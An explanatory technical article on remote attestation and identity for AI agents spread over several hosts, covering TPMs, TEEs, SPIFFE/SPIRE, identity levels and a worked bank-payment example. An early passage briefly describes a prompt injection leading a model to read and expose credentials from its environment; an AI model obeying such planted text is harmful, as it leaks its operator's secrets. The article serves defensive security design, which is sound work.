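# Proving the identity of an AI agent that runs on several machines

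## What attestation proves, and how an agent comes to span several machines

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party what hardware it has and what software it is running. A machine with the right password or key can still be running software that someone has tampered with, and an ordinary login would not reveal the tampering. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, give the example of a bank server that turns away any system it cannot confirm is in a good state.

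An AI agent is a language model together with the program, instructions, memory and tools that let it act. These parts often run on different machines, sometimes with different owners. When an agent like this tells a bank to pay someone, the bank has to work out which machines contributed to the order and what it needs to know about each.

### How the parts come apart

Some agents start out with their parts on one machine. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that began this way before Anthropic separated the parts. At first, Anthropic kept most of each agent in a single container, a packaged environment that isolates a program and its files from the rest of the computer. The container held the control program (Anthropic calls it the "harness"), which calls the model and passes on the model's requests to use tools. It also held the sandbox where the model's code ran and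 the log of everything that had happened so far.

This was simple to build but awkward to run. When a container crashed, the session was lost. Engineers could hardly debug a stuck session, because looking inside meant opening an environment that often held a customer's data. Customers who wanted the agent to work inside their own private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the control program themselves. Code that the model had written also ran in the same environment as the credentials, so a prompt injection (text that an attacker plants in the agent's input to redirect it) could expose them just by getting the model to read its own environment.

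So Anthropic moved the control program out of the container and stored the log apart from both. If the control program crashes, a new one can read the log and resume where the old one stopped. Access tokens for custom tools sit in a vault, and a separate proxy fetches them when the model calls a tool, so the control program never handles them. Sessions also no longer wait for containers they might not need. Anthropic reports that the median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60 per cent, and the 95th-percentile wait by over 90 per cent. These gains give operators little reason to put the parts back together, but they also mean working with an agent that is no longer a single container or machine.

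Take a company whose agent pays supplier invoices. It runs on four hosts, a host being one physical or virtual machine:

- Host A runs the control program.
- Host B, a server with graphics processors (GPUs), runs the model.
- Host C keeps the memory store, with suppliers' account numbers and earlier payments.
- Host D runs a tool worker, which opens invoices and executes code.

When the agent pays an invoice, D extracts the text and the amount. A sends these to B with the agent's instructions, and the model returns a proposed payment. A then looks up the supplier's account number on C and sends a payment order to the bank. The bank's server is connected only to A and has to accept or refuse the order.

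### Authentication, authorisation and attestation

Authentication establishes who is at the other end of a connection, and authorisation settles what that party may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists separate questions about each. The bank needs authentication to know who sent an order and authorisation to know whether the order falls within the agent's spending limit, and neither check can replace the other.

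Many agents already fall short at authentication. An API key or a bearer token is a string that a service accepts from whoever presents it, so it does not prove identity, as Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn in NIST's *Back to the Future*. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9 per cent treat agents as identities in their own right.

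A private key that never leaves its holder is much better, because the holder signs something new each time and an eavesdropper gets nothing reusable. But a valid signature proves to the bank only that something with access to the key produced it. If an intruder replaces the control program on A and the replacement can still reach the key, its orders will also carry valid signatures. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, makes the same point about the signed logs that agents keep of their own actions. An operator could swap in a different model, and the log would still be well formed and correctly signed.

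Attestation is aimed at this gap. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) has the contrast in one line: the credential proves the identity, and attestation proves the integrity of what the identity rests on. (Usage varies. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also applies the word to assurances about a model's performance or fairness, which is a much wider sense than the one here.)

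Attestation cannot replace authorisation. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The bank is in the same position, since thousands of machines could run an identical, unmodified payment program and only a few of them should be able to draw on this company's account. Attestation also does not show that an order is sensible. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of protected hardware for agents, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) stress that attestation cannot establish that an agent's goals are correct or its inputs truthful. The approved control program may well pay a convincing forged invoice.

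### Hashes, certificates and protected hardware

Attestation relies on a few standard tools. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length value. Changing one character of the file changes the value, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same value. In attestation, a measurement is the hash of a piece of software or data, which others use to recognise it. The holder of a private key uses it to make a digital signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, so a party that trusts the signer can accept a key it has not seen before.

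A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that stores keys and signs a record of what a machine has loaded. As the machine starts, its boot software sends the chip a measurement of each component, and the chip accumulates these in registers whose final values depend on the exact sequence of measurements. On request, the chip signs the register values to produce a statement called a quote. Birkholz and colleagues caution that a TPM relies on other software for its measurements and inspects nothing itself. The proof is therefore only as good as the chip and that software together.

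A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's administrator should not be able to read or alter. According to RAND, the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation, so the protection holds even if an attacker controls the operating system. Forough and colleagues explain that Intel SGX protects selected parts of an application, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to GPU memory, which holds the model's weights and working data on host B. TEEs can also produce signed measurements of their contents, so a host may attest with a TPM, a TEE or both. Either way, attestation depends on a root of trust, the hardware or key that everyone has to trust without proof.

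A workload identity is a credential for a running program, as opposed to a person or a machine. SPIFFE is an open standard for naming running programs and giving them short-lived credentials, and SPIRE is its reference software. A SPIRE process on each host checks a program before issuing it a credential. Otsuka and colleagues list the properties it can check, including the program's user ID, the hash of its container image and details of its cloud account. A rogue program on host A therefore cannot get the control program's credential simply by requesting it. However, Otsuka and colleagues object that every current mechanism of this kind authenticates the container but not the model weights and instructions that determine what the agent does.

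### One attestation, step by step

The standard vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, which the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body) announced in January 2023. It is an architecture rather than a protocol, so it defines roles and messages but leaves the data formats to others.

The attester, here host A, produces evidence, which is a signed statement about its own state. The verifier checks the evidence against the values it expects, and the relying party, here the bank's payment server, acts on the result. The verifier could be a separate service that the bank runs or hires. An endorser, usually the hardware manufacturer, vouches to the verifier for A's ability to measure and sign. A reference value provider, which here would be whoever built the control program, gives the verifier the expected measurements.

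With a TPM on host A, the exchange runs as follows:

1. A asks to submit a payment order. The payment server requests a nonce, an unpredictable number for one-time use, from the verifier and passes it to A.
2. A's TPM signs its register values together with the nonce. The result is the evidence.
3. A sends the evidence to the payment server, which forwards it to the verifier without interpreting it.
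4. The verifier uses the manufacturer's endorsement to check the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it issued, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
5. The verifier returns a signed result, which may be a plain pass or fail or may carry more detail, along with the period for which it is valid.
6. The payment server applies the bank's own rules to the result and to everything else it knows about the order, and accepts or refuses.

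The nonce provides freshness, the assurance that evidence describes the present state and is not a replayed message. If the payment server receives the nonce at time *t*₁ and executes the payment at time *t*₂, the bank can insist that *t*₂ − *t*₁ stay below some threshold. This limits the age of the signature but not of the measurements A signed, which the TPM may have recorded when the machine started weeks ago. A's state can also change a moment after it signs. Birkholz and colleagues accept that some such gap always remains, and the aim is to make it short enough for the relying party to tolerate.

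RFC 9334 also describes the "passport model", an alternative to the "background-check model" above. A sends its evidence to the verifier beforehand, receives a signed result and presents that result to the bank. A can show the same result to several relying parties, and the bank never handles the raw evidence. But the bank has to decide how old a result it will accept.

In both arrangements the bank's payment server needs to trust only the verifier's key, and the verifier trusts the manufacturer. The company still affects the result through the reference values. If the company alone supplies them, a pass means that A runs what the company approved, and the bank still has to decide whether that is good enough. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice. The bank makes that choice, and the verifier's result can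 inform it.

Sokolov ran a small version of this exchange with a software-emulated TPM and a record of an agent's action in place of a payment order. Evidence from the expected state passed. When he changed the measurement that stood for the model, the signature was still valid but the comparison failed. A quote replayed from an earlier run failed the nonce check. He also included a hash of the action's outcome in the data that the TPM signed, so a forged outcome presented with a valid quote failed too. The bank would want a link like this, because without one an attacker could attach A's genuine evidence to a different order. The experiment shows little more than that the steps fit together, because an emulated chip gives no hardware guarantee, the model measurement was a placeholder rather than the hash of a real model file, and everything ran on one workstation.

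### From one machine to four

Suppose host A passes. The bank now has good reason to believe that the approved control program started on A. But the proposal to pay came from B, the account number from C and the amount from D. An intruder who changes one record on C can redirect the money without affecting A's evidence.

Forough and colleagues point out a general problem, that protecting one component of an agent does not automatically protect the rest. If the model, memory, credentials and tool checks all sit inside one attested environment, security depends mostly on that environment and on what enters and leaves it. If attested agents are spread over several environments, security also depends on the links between them, how fresh each proof is and how each party comes to trust the others. They found no broadly established framework that covers all of this for agents in production.

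RFC 9334 allows for a device made of several attesters. One of its examples is a group of routers managed as one, where the main router collects evidence from the others and passes it to the verifier. There, though, the other routers reach the main one only through physical network links. Hosts A to D may sit in different data centres, and four valid pieces of evidence do not by themselves show that the hosts are serving the same agent. Designs made for AI agents can also leave gaps in what they check. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a system in which a monitor checks the model, tools and instructions just before the agent runs, but agents that the request reaches later, in another organisation, get no such check.

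Official guidance has not settled the matter. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked whether agent identities should be tied to specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They left external agents from untrusted sources out of their project's first phase. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has released a summary of the comments it received and is still collecting more, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

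Anyone building or judging such an identity must therefore decide what a single host has to prove about its hardware, the program it runs and any model or instructions it holds. They must also decide what further proof the bank needs before treating A, B, C and D as one agent with authority to pay.

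## Choosing what the identity refers to

When the company registers its invoice agent with the bank, the bank stores a name and attaches a spending limit to it. The name could refer to host A, to the control program running there, to the approved combination of code and model, or to the copy of the agent that started this morning. It could also refer to the agent that the company has used since spring and expects to keep after replacing every machine and the model. The choice makes little practical difference while a single copy runs and nothing breaks, so a builder can get by without making it. It starts to matter when a machine fails or the company starts a second copy.

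### Five candidates

The host's identity is the easiest to prove. A's TPM holds a key that never leaves the chip, and the company can reinstall all the software on A without changing the key. The key therefore identifies only the machine, and someone who checked only the key couldn't tell two agents on A apart.

A process is what the operating system counts as one execution of a program, and its identity ends when the program stops. A fixed configuration is identified by a single measurement of its code, model and instructions, so any machine that loads the same files will produce the same value.

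An instance is one running copy of the whole agent, so it can include processes on all four hosts. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) assigns identity at this level and requires two copies of the same software running at the same time to have different identities.

An agent that persists while its instances come and go is harder to identify because no chip or file defines it. It exists as an entry in somebody's records, and the owner decides which instances belong to it. Anyone who relies on the agent's name also relies on those records and on whoever keeps them.

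| What the name refers to | After a restart | After a model update | After a hardware replacement | When a second copy starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Same identity | Same identity | New identity, once the chip holding the key goes | Copies on one host share it; copies on different hosts do not |
| Process | New identity | Same only if the process keeps running, as A's can while B loads a new model | New identity | Each copy has its own |
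| Fixed configuration of code and model | Same identity | New identity | Same identity | All copies share it |
| Running instance | New if the whole agent restarts; the owner's rules decide if only one part does | Same only if the agent keeps running throughout | Same only if the agent keeps running throughout | Each copy has its own |
| Lasting agent | Same identity | Same, if the owner still counts it as the same agent | Same identity | All copies share it |

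If the identity refers to an instance, the operator needs rules for what counts as the same instance. When a new control program takes over from one that crashed, as Anthropic's redesigned service allows, the process is new, but the operator has to decide whether the instance is too. Calling it the same instance seems reasonable if the operator knows that the old process has stopped. If the old process is only slow to answer, two processes could act under one instance's identity.

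No single row meets all the bank's needs. The bank wants the spending limit to stay in force when a server fails, which is a reason for the identity to refer to the lasting agent. But the bank may also want to know when the company changes the model, and it couldn't tell from the lasting agent's name, which would stay the same.

### A stable name with instance and session identifiers

The usual solution is to use several identifiers together. The agent keeps one stable name. Each running copy gets an instance identifier, and each stretch of work, such as one batch of invoices, gets a session identifier. The attestation evidence carries the measurement of the code and model separately, so the company can update the model without renaming the agent.

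The bank needs the stable name to enforce the spending limit. Suppose the limit is *L* per day and the company runs *k* copies. If the bank counts each copy's spending separately, the copies can spend up to *kL* a day between them, and a copy that restarts under a new identifier gets a fresh allowance. If it counts all spending under the agent's name, they can spend at most *L* a day in total, however many copies there are.

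If the bank records only the name, though, it cannot tell which copy sent an order. Two orders for the same invoice could come from one copy retrying after a lost reply or from two copies that both picked up the invoice. If one copy starts sending fraudulent orders, the bank can stop it only by blocking every copy, and investigators cannot later separate its orders from the others.

Sharif finds the same weakness in OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one application act for a user on another service. OAuth's audit trail identifies the registered client application, and revoking access cuts off that client. Several agents can run inside one client, so the audit trail can't show which agent acted, and revocation can't cut off just one of them.

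Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, works through a small case in which an engineer and a coding agent both manage the company's cloud systems from the engineer's laptop, and administrators want to know which of them deleted a storage bucket. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already put session identifiers in the settings they pass to the tools they start. Steele proposes that the company's login service copy three facts into the token it issues: whether a human or an agent is acting, which agent it is, and which session. An AWS feature can then carry those facts into CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity.

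This improvement is easy to make and probably good enough for finding honest mistakes. Steele assumes that agents generally do not try to hide, which is fair for an ordinary coding agent in normal use. But the agent supplies the session identifier itself, so an intruder who controls the agent could supply a different one, and the login service would need an independent check to detect the change.

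Sharif's wider framework has five layers: identity, authorisation, attestation, evidence and trust. The identity layer has to establish who is acting, which implementation the instance runs and on whose behalf it acts. Authorisation has its usual meaning, attestation covers who vouches for the agent, and trust covers whether to keep dealing with it. Sharif uses "evidence" to mean records that anyone can check later, such as a chain of hashes; RFC 9334 uses the word differently. A hash can reveal later changes to a record but cannot show that the record was true when somebody wrote it, so Sharif goes too far in holding that such records do not depend on the honesty of whoever produced them.

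Still, the separation is useful because the company can lower the agent's spending limit, or the bank can come to trust it less, without either having to change the agent's name. But better names do little good if nobody checks them, and Sharif's own survey in April 2026 suggests that many services do not check. It covered more than 1,900 servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, and 99.4 per cent had no cryptographic identity checks, message signatures or protection against replay.

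### What AWS names

Amazon Web Services (AWS) now offers identities at two of these levels. Its older product, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, is a service for running agents. *interface IWorkloadIdentity* defines an AgentCore workload identity as the stable identity of an agent in an account's directory. *Understanding workload identities* adds that this identity persists when the agent moves to a different deployment environment or changes how it logs in. The agent might use an AWS role for one service, an OAuth token for another and an API key for a third, all under the same identity. AWS also keeps the tokens in a vault and lists the agents in a central directory. The workload identity therefore belongs in the last row of the table, because it refers to a lasting agent whose existence depends on AWS's records.

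In December 2026 AWS previewed a finer-grained form of identity. Programs on AWS get their permissions by taking on a role, and many programs often share one. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) explains that companies shared roles because they had no easy way to give programs separate identities, and that an intruder in one program could then put the whole system at risk. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that the preview lets a company tell apart agents that share a role. The company can use the separate identities in its access rules and see in CloudTrail which workload did what. A workload can also prove its identity to outside services with a credential in the SPIFFE format.

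AWS compares facts about a running program with a template to issue it an identity. The template presumably determines whether two copies of the invoice agent get different identities, since one that uses only facts common to both copies would give both the same identity. Before relying on the copies having different identities, a builder should start two and check the log.

The AWS service that runs the program supplies these facts. Biometric Update calls them attestation information, but the bank would be relying on AWS's account of what AWS is running. That is a different kind of proof from a measurement that the bank's own verifier checks against the company's reference values. AWS's account may be enough for the bank, as it will be for many relying parties, but the bank should know which kind of proof it has.

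The preview works with AgentCore and with Amazon's Elastic Kubernetes Service, which runs containers. If the company rents host B from another GPU provider, AWS can identify the control program on A, but it has no comparable first-hand knowledge of B. The credentials are also short-lived. 林 gives a maximum lifetime of one hour for JSON Web Tokens and a default of 12 hours for X.509 certificates, which administrators can shorten to one hour. A thief could use a stolen certificate until it expired, unless the receiving service learned of the theft some other way.

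AWS plans to go further down the same road. With a service called IAM for Agents, announced at its 2026 conference, AWS will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, as ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports. (A sub-agent is one that another agent starts to do part of a job.)

Names from one cloud may also have to work in another. Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* (2026) explains how to connect SPIFFE identities with Entra, Microsoft's identity service, so that an agent on AWS can exchange its token for one from Entra. If two copies of the agent have identical AWS identities, the exchange alone can't distinguish them, so Entra needs other information to tell them apart.

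### One device for each identity

AWS can create as many identities as a customer asks for. This is a problem for a service that gives every new agent a free trial or one vote, because one person can pose as ten thousand agents. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) tries to make such attacks expensive by tying identities to physical hardware.

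Drake proposes one worldwide registry. Each agent gets a permanent identifier of 20 random consonants, and competing companies called registrars check its hardware and issue its credentials. For the strongest grade of identity, the agent proves that it controls a TPM with a manufacturer's certificate. The next grade uses a physical security token such as a YubiKey. The registry stores a fingerprint of each device and never lets the same device support a second identity. An identity may have several devices but needs at least one, so the number of identities in these two grades can't exceed the number of devices ever enrolled. Somebody who wants *N* fake agents in these grades and has to buy the hardware pays at least *N* times the price of the cheapest accepted device.

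This limit does not apply to Drake's three lower grades, which cover secure enclaves, virtual TPMs and ordinary software keys. A cloud operator can create virtual TPMs at will, so counting them does not show how many machines there are. Drake's May 2026 version made a broader claim, listing virtual TPMs among the anchors and calling large-scale fraud economically infeasible. The version to read is 05, dated 27 October 2026, which has the narrower rule.

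The defence has limits even in the top two grades. A company with 5,000 servers already owns 5,000 TPMs, and a criminal who has taken over 5,000 office computers in effect has as many. The scheme adds the most expense for an attacker who starts with no machines. A service that accepts the grade on a credential also has to trust that the registrar checked the hardware properly.

This protection makes it harder for an agent to change machines. The agent has to sign the request with a key that is already active, and the new device has to pass the full enrolment check. The registry then adds the new device and permanently disables the old one in a single step. If the only enrolled device breaks, nobody can regain control of the identity, although its record remains. Drake intends this, since otherwise a thief could claim to have lost the device and enrol another. A careful owner would enrol a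 spare token and lock it away.

Moving to the cloud is worse, because an identity can go up to a stronger group of grades but never down. An agent enrolled with the TPM in the company's own server therefore cannot replace it with the virtual TPM of a rented machine. It would have to keep using an accepted physical device or start again under a new identity without its history. Running several agents on one server is also difficult, because the server's TPM normally supports one identity and each further agent would need its own token. The registry never releases a device, even after its agent has shut down permanently, so a company that buys a used server may find that its TPM is already registered to someone else's retired agent.

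The company would do better to enrol only host A and a spare token under the invoice agent's identity, even though Drake allows several devices and all four hosts could be enrolled. The registry accepts a signature from any one active device, so if all four were enrolled, host D, which opens files from strangers, could log in as the whole agent. An intruder on D could even sign a request to shut the identity down permanently, although Drake offers an optional hold that lets the registrar block such a request.

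The enrolment check also does not cover the software on the machine, so the registry has the same limitation as any other scheme that checks only a key.

Drake's registry and Sharif's framework are both proposals submitted to the IETF as individual Internet-Drafts. The IETF has adopted neither, and neither is a standard. A draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it, and Drake's changed considerably between May and October. A builder can borrow the ideas now but can't count on a bank recognising the credentials.

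### The invoice agent

The bank should attach the account and the spending limit to the company's lasting agent. The keys on A, B, C and D should identify only the hosts. When the GPU server B fails and the company replaces it, the bank sees new evidence for a host but is still dealing with the same customer. When the company updates the model, the measurement changes but the name stays the same. The bank can ask to be notified of such updates.

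Suppose the company starts a second copy at the end of the month, with its control program on a new host, E. Both copies use the model on B and the memory on C, so B's host identity cannot show which copy a request belongs to. Each control program therefore has to send its instance identifier with every request to B and C. The payment orders need the same instance identifier and a session identifier.

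If both copies pick up the same invoice, the bank receives two orders with the same agent name but different instance identifiers, and it can hold the second. If both orders come from the same instance in the same session, the second is more likely to be a retry. If the copy on E starts paying forged invoices, the bank can block that copy while the one on A keeps working.

For this to work, the company needs a separate service to assign the instance identifiers and put each one in a signed credential, tied to a key that the other copy cannot use. If each control program writes its own identifier, an intruder on E can write A's identifier on a forged order, and the bank will block the wrong copy.

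## Proving the machine and the process

An instance identifier tied to a key is useful only if the key is on a genuine machine and the right program is using it. To establish this for host A, the verifier first identifies the machine, checks what software the machine loaded, and makes sure the machine's components belong together. Once these checks pass, the verifier can ask which process on A is the control program and what key that process holds. The answers can go out of date within seconds, so some checks have to run again while the agent works.

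### Genuine hardware

A's maker puts a key pair in the TPM at the factory and signs a certificate for the public half. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes how to check that certificate. The procedure was written for routers and switches, but most of it suits a server too. The certificate gives the machine's serial number, and a chain of certificates links it to the maker's root key, which the verifier already trusts. The TPM then signs a nonce, which someone who had only copied the certificate could not do.

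The TPM signs its quotes with a different key, the attestation key. If one key did both jobs, malicious software on A could write a false quote, hand it to the chip as ordinary data and get a valid signature on it. The attestation key signs only statements that the chip has put together itself. Both keys' certificates must show the same serial number and come from the same maker. Otherwise, a compromised machine could prove its identity and then present a healthy machine's quote as its own.

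A maker's certificate does not show who owns the machine, so the company may want to issue its own certificate for a key in A's TPM. SPIRL's *TPM Device Identity*, a vendor's guide to setting this up, combines three proofs:

1. The TPM creates a fresh attestation key and uses it to certify that the company's key is in the same chip.
2. The TPM signs a nonce with the company's key.
3. The server encrypts a secret that only the chip holding both a particular factory key and the fresh attestation key can open, and A has to send the secret back.

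All of this identifies the chip, which a thief could move. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if someone puts A's TPM into a counterfeit machine, the verifier may be unable to tell the two machines apart, so they advise guarding the hardware.

### What the machine loaded

Each register in a TPM holds one hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. It can only give the chip a new measurement, which the chip combines with what is already there:

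new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two byte strings end to end. The calculation is simple enough that the firmware company 3mdeb (2020) reproduces it in a shell script.

Suppose A loads its firmware, then a boot loader, then the operating system's kernel, and that all three measurements go into one register. The register starts at a known value *R*₀, usually all zeros:

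- *R*₁ = H(*R*₀ || firmware measurement)
- *R*₂ = H(*R*₁ || boot loader measurement)
- *R*₃ = H(*R*₂ || kernel measurement)

A small piece of trusted code measures the firmware before running it. The firmware then does the same for the boot loader, and the boot loader does the same for the kernel. The firmware sends the boot loader's measurement to the TPM before the boot loader runs, so a tampered boot loader cannot prevent that measurement from being recorded.

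The effect is easier to see with small numbers, so this example replaces H with a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 10, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The approved firmware, boot loader and kernel have the measurements 12, 45 and 80, and an intruder's boot loader has the measurement 46.

| Step | Register on the approved machine | Register with the altered boot loader |
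|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware | 12 | 12 |
| Boot loader | 68 | 69 |
| Kernel | 81 | 91 |

The kernel is identical in both columns, but the final values differ because the earlier change carries through. The final value also depends on the order of the measurements. If the approved boot loader's measurement went in before the firmware's, the register would end at 44.

The toy rule is insecure because the altered boot loader, once running, can send the TPM any number. If it reports 70 for the kernel instead of 80, the register returns to 81, which hides the change. A real hash function such as SHA-256 is necessary because, with it, nobody has a practical way to find a number that restores the register's original value. Fedorkow and colleagues also insist that an intruder must not be able to clear the register without going back through the trusted starting code.

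Nothing measures that starting code, and neither the TPM nor its maker can guarantee that it is sound, so the verifier has to trust it. If an intruder controls the code, every later measurement is worthless.

Real machines spread their measurements over several registers, and one register can hold thousands. Firmware, boot loader and kernel normally load in a fixed order, so their supplier can publish the expected final value. Programs that start later, including A's control program, load in an order that varies between starts, so A has to send the verifier a log of their measurements along with the quote. On Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) measures these programs.

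The log needs no signature because the verifier repeats the calculation with the log's measurements and compares the result with the register value that the TPM signed. If the two match, nobody has added, removed or reordered an entry, and the verifier can compare each entry with its reference value.

The quote still doesn't cover changes to a program in memory after it loads. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude continuous checks of running software from their scope, along with virtual machines and containers. If A is a virtual machine, the software underneath it also needs a chain of measurements.

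### Parts that belong together

Host B, the GPU server, contains several processors that each load their own software. Even a perfect record of what the main processor loaded would not show that someone had replaced the network card's firmware. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) covers servers like this, in which separate roots of trust measure separate components.

A verifier that checks each component separately can miss a substitution. Suppose an intruder has altered B's network card and answers the verifier's challenge with a report from a healthy card in another server. The maker's certificate is valid, the firmware is current and the nonce is fresh, so the report passes those checks. The verifier can detect the substitution only if it knows which card B is supposed to contain.

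Google therefore writes a signed policy for each machine. For every root of trust in the machine, the policy lists:

- the certificate that its signatures must lead back to
- its unique hardware identity
- its firmware version
- the measurements expected at each stage of starting up
- its physical position in the machine

Before giving a machine any work, Google's job scheduler challenges all of the machine's roots of trust with nonces and checks their signed answers against the policy. A controller inside the machine relays the messages but cannot forge the answers, so Google does not have to trust it. If the machine passes, it receives user data and short-lived credentials. If it fails, it gets no customer work, and Google's repair system tries to reinstall its software.

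Google stores each policy on the machine it describes, so the scheduler doesn't depend on a database. An intruder who edits the policy invalidates Google's signature. The intruder could try restoring an older policy that allowed vulnerable firmware, so every policy has a serial number that Google can revoke, and the schedulers keep a local list of revocations. Because each policy describes a particular machine, somebody has to issue a new one whenever a technician swaps a card. Google also reports that most failures come from faulty software updates, not attacks. Whoever runs B should expect the same and be ready to stop an update when failures start to rise.

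*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check GPUs like B's. Each GPU must provide a signed report, and the whole machine fails if any GPU fails. The framework is a draft that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, released for comment in May. It derives the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the main processor's, so an intruder cannot combine a fresh report from one with an old report from the other. But someone could forward the nonce to a GPU in another server and have it signed there, so B also needs a list of hardware identities like Google's.

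### The right process on the machine

Dozens of processes may be running on A, and only one is the control program. SPIRE finds it in two stages, which SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes in detail. A central server holds the rules and signs the credentials that the local SPIRE process on each host hands out. (SPIFFE calls the local process an agent, although it involves no AI.)

In the first stage, node attestation, the local process proves to the server which host it is on. It may do this with a key in A's TPM. On AWS, it usually sends an instance identity document, in which AWS describes the virtual machine, and the server checks the document with AWS. The server then gives the local process a credential of its own, along with the rules and credentials for the programs that belong on that host.

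The second stage, workload attestation, takes place entirely on A:

1. The control program connects to the local SPIRE process and asks for its identity. It presents no password or key.
2. The local process asks the kernel who is calling. On Linux, according to a guide by the software vendor Evertrust, the kernel supplies the caller's process number, user ID and group ID.
3. The local process uses the process number to look up more, such as the program's location on disk or its container image.
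4. It compares these facts with the conditions that the company registered, and hands over the matching credential.

This way, the control program doesn't need a password to get its first credential. The company would have to store such a password on A, where an intruder might find it.

However, the SPIRE server never examines the control program. It relies on the local process, which relies on the kernel. An intruder who controls A's kernel can make it report that a malicious process belongs to the right user and comes from the right file. The local process would then give the malicious process the credential, and the server would detect nothing unusual.

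Workload attestation is therefore no more reliable than the evidence that A is running a kernel that hasn't been tampered with. The node proofs that SPIFFE lists establish which host this is, but a correctly identified host can still be running a compromised kernel. Spina and colleagues therefore conclude that SPIRE's own checks do not meet their requirements. They suggest using the two systems together, with SPIRE issuing and renewing credentials only while the host passes attestation. Any company that uses SPIRE for a payment agent should do this.

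The company also has to choose its conditions carefully. If it registers only a user ID, any program that user runs can get the identity, and if it registers only a file path, any program placed at that path can get it. A hash of the program or its container image is a much stricter condition.

### A key that stays where it is

The control program now needs a private key for signing payment orders. If the company keeps the key in a file, an intruder who copies the file can sign from any machine in the world. Microsoft's *ADR 0010* (2026), a proposed design for its AgentMesh identity software, tries to let the bank tell such a key from one inside protected hardware. It distinguishes three origins:

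- A local key is an ordinary software key with no hardware protection.
- A released key comes from a key service, which sends it into a TEE after the TEE passes attestation.
- A TEE-generated key begins life inside the TEE, and the evidence ties its public half to that environment.

Microsoft prefers released keys for production on its Azure cloud, but rates TEE-generated keys as the most firmly tied to one place. The choice also affects what the invoice agent's key identifies. A key service could release the same key to two copies of the agent if both pass, whereas a key that is generated inside one copy's TEE and never leaves it belongs only to that copy. The company should therefore use TEE-generated keys for its instance identifiers, even though it will have to register each new key.

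The bank's verifier must also be able to connect the key with the evidence. Microsoft does this by putting one hash inside the statement that the processor signs:

SHA-256(label || length of name || name || length of challenge ID || challenge ID || nonce || hash of public key)

The label is a fixed piece of text that identifies the format. The name is the agent's, and the challenge ID and nonce belong to the current exchange. The verifier has the expected value of each of these, so it calculates the hash itself and compares it with the one it received. If an intruder has swapped in another public key, used evidence from a different agent or reused an old nonce, the two hashes will differ.

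Without the lengths, the name "pay1" followed by the challenge ID "23" would give the same bytes as "pay12" followed by "3", and evidence for one agent could pass as evidence for another.

AgentMesh's first version would support only AMD's SEV-SNP, with TPM support to follow. The technique should also work with TPMs, because the 32-byte hash fits in the nonce of a TPM 2.0 quote.

An intruder who takes over the running control program can still use a key even if the key cannot leave A. The company can set the TPM to release a key only when its registers hold approved values, but an attack in memory does not change those values. TEEs have a similar limit. Spina and colleagues note that a key in a confidential virtual machine's ordinary memory is less safe than one in hardware-isolated storage that the machine's kernel cannot reach. They require operators to disclose which kind of storage they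 use.

### How long the proof lasts

Because A's state can change soon after it signs a quote, the verifier has to keep checking.

Spina and colleagues recommend a default interval of 60 seconds between checks of the running system. If a host sends nothing for twice the interval, the system treats it as failed, so an intruder can't hide a bad result by cutting the connection. They also recommend that credentials last no more than two or three times the interval, and that an operator or relying party be able to demand an immediate check, as the bank might before a very large payment.

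These numbers limit how long an intruder can keep using A's identity. Let *τ* be the interval between checks and *c* the lifetime of a credential. Suppose the intruder breaks in just after a check and A renews its credential just before the next one. The next check fails at time *τ*, but the credential remains valid until *τ* + *c* unless the bank learns of the failure sooner. With *τ* = 60 seconds and *c* = 180 seconds, the intruder has at most four minutes. With the 12-hour certificates that AWS issues by default in its preview, the limit would be 12 hours and one minute.

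This calculation assumes that the check detects the intrusion. The framework's basic kernel checks compare the table of system calls, the table of interrupt handlers and the list of loaded modules with approved versions. An intruder can leave all three unchanged and still divert kernel functions through Linux's own tracing features. Spina and colleagues admit this gap and require operators who don't check for such diversions to disclose it. The checks would also normally miss a change to a value in a program's memory, such as the account number in a pending payment. A machine that passes a check every 60 seconds may therefore have been compromised for much longer than 60 seconds.

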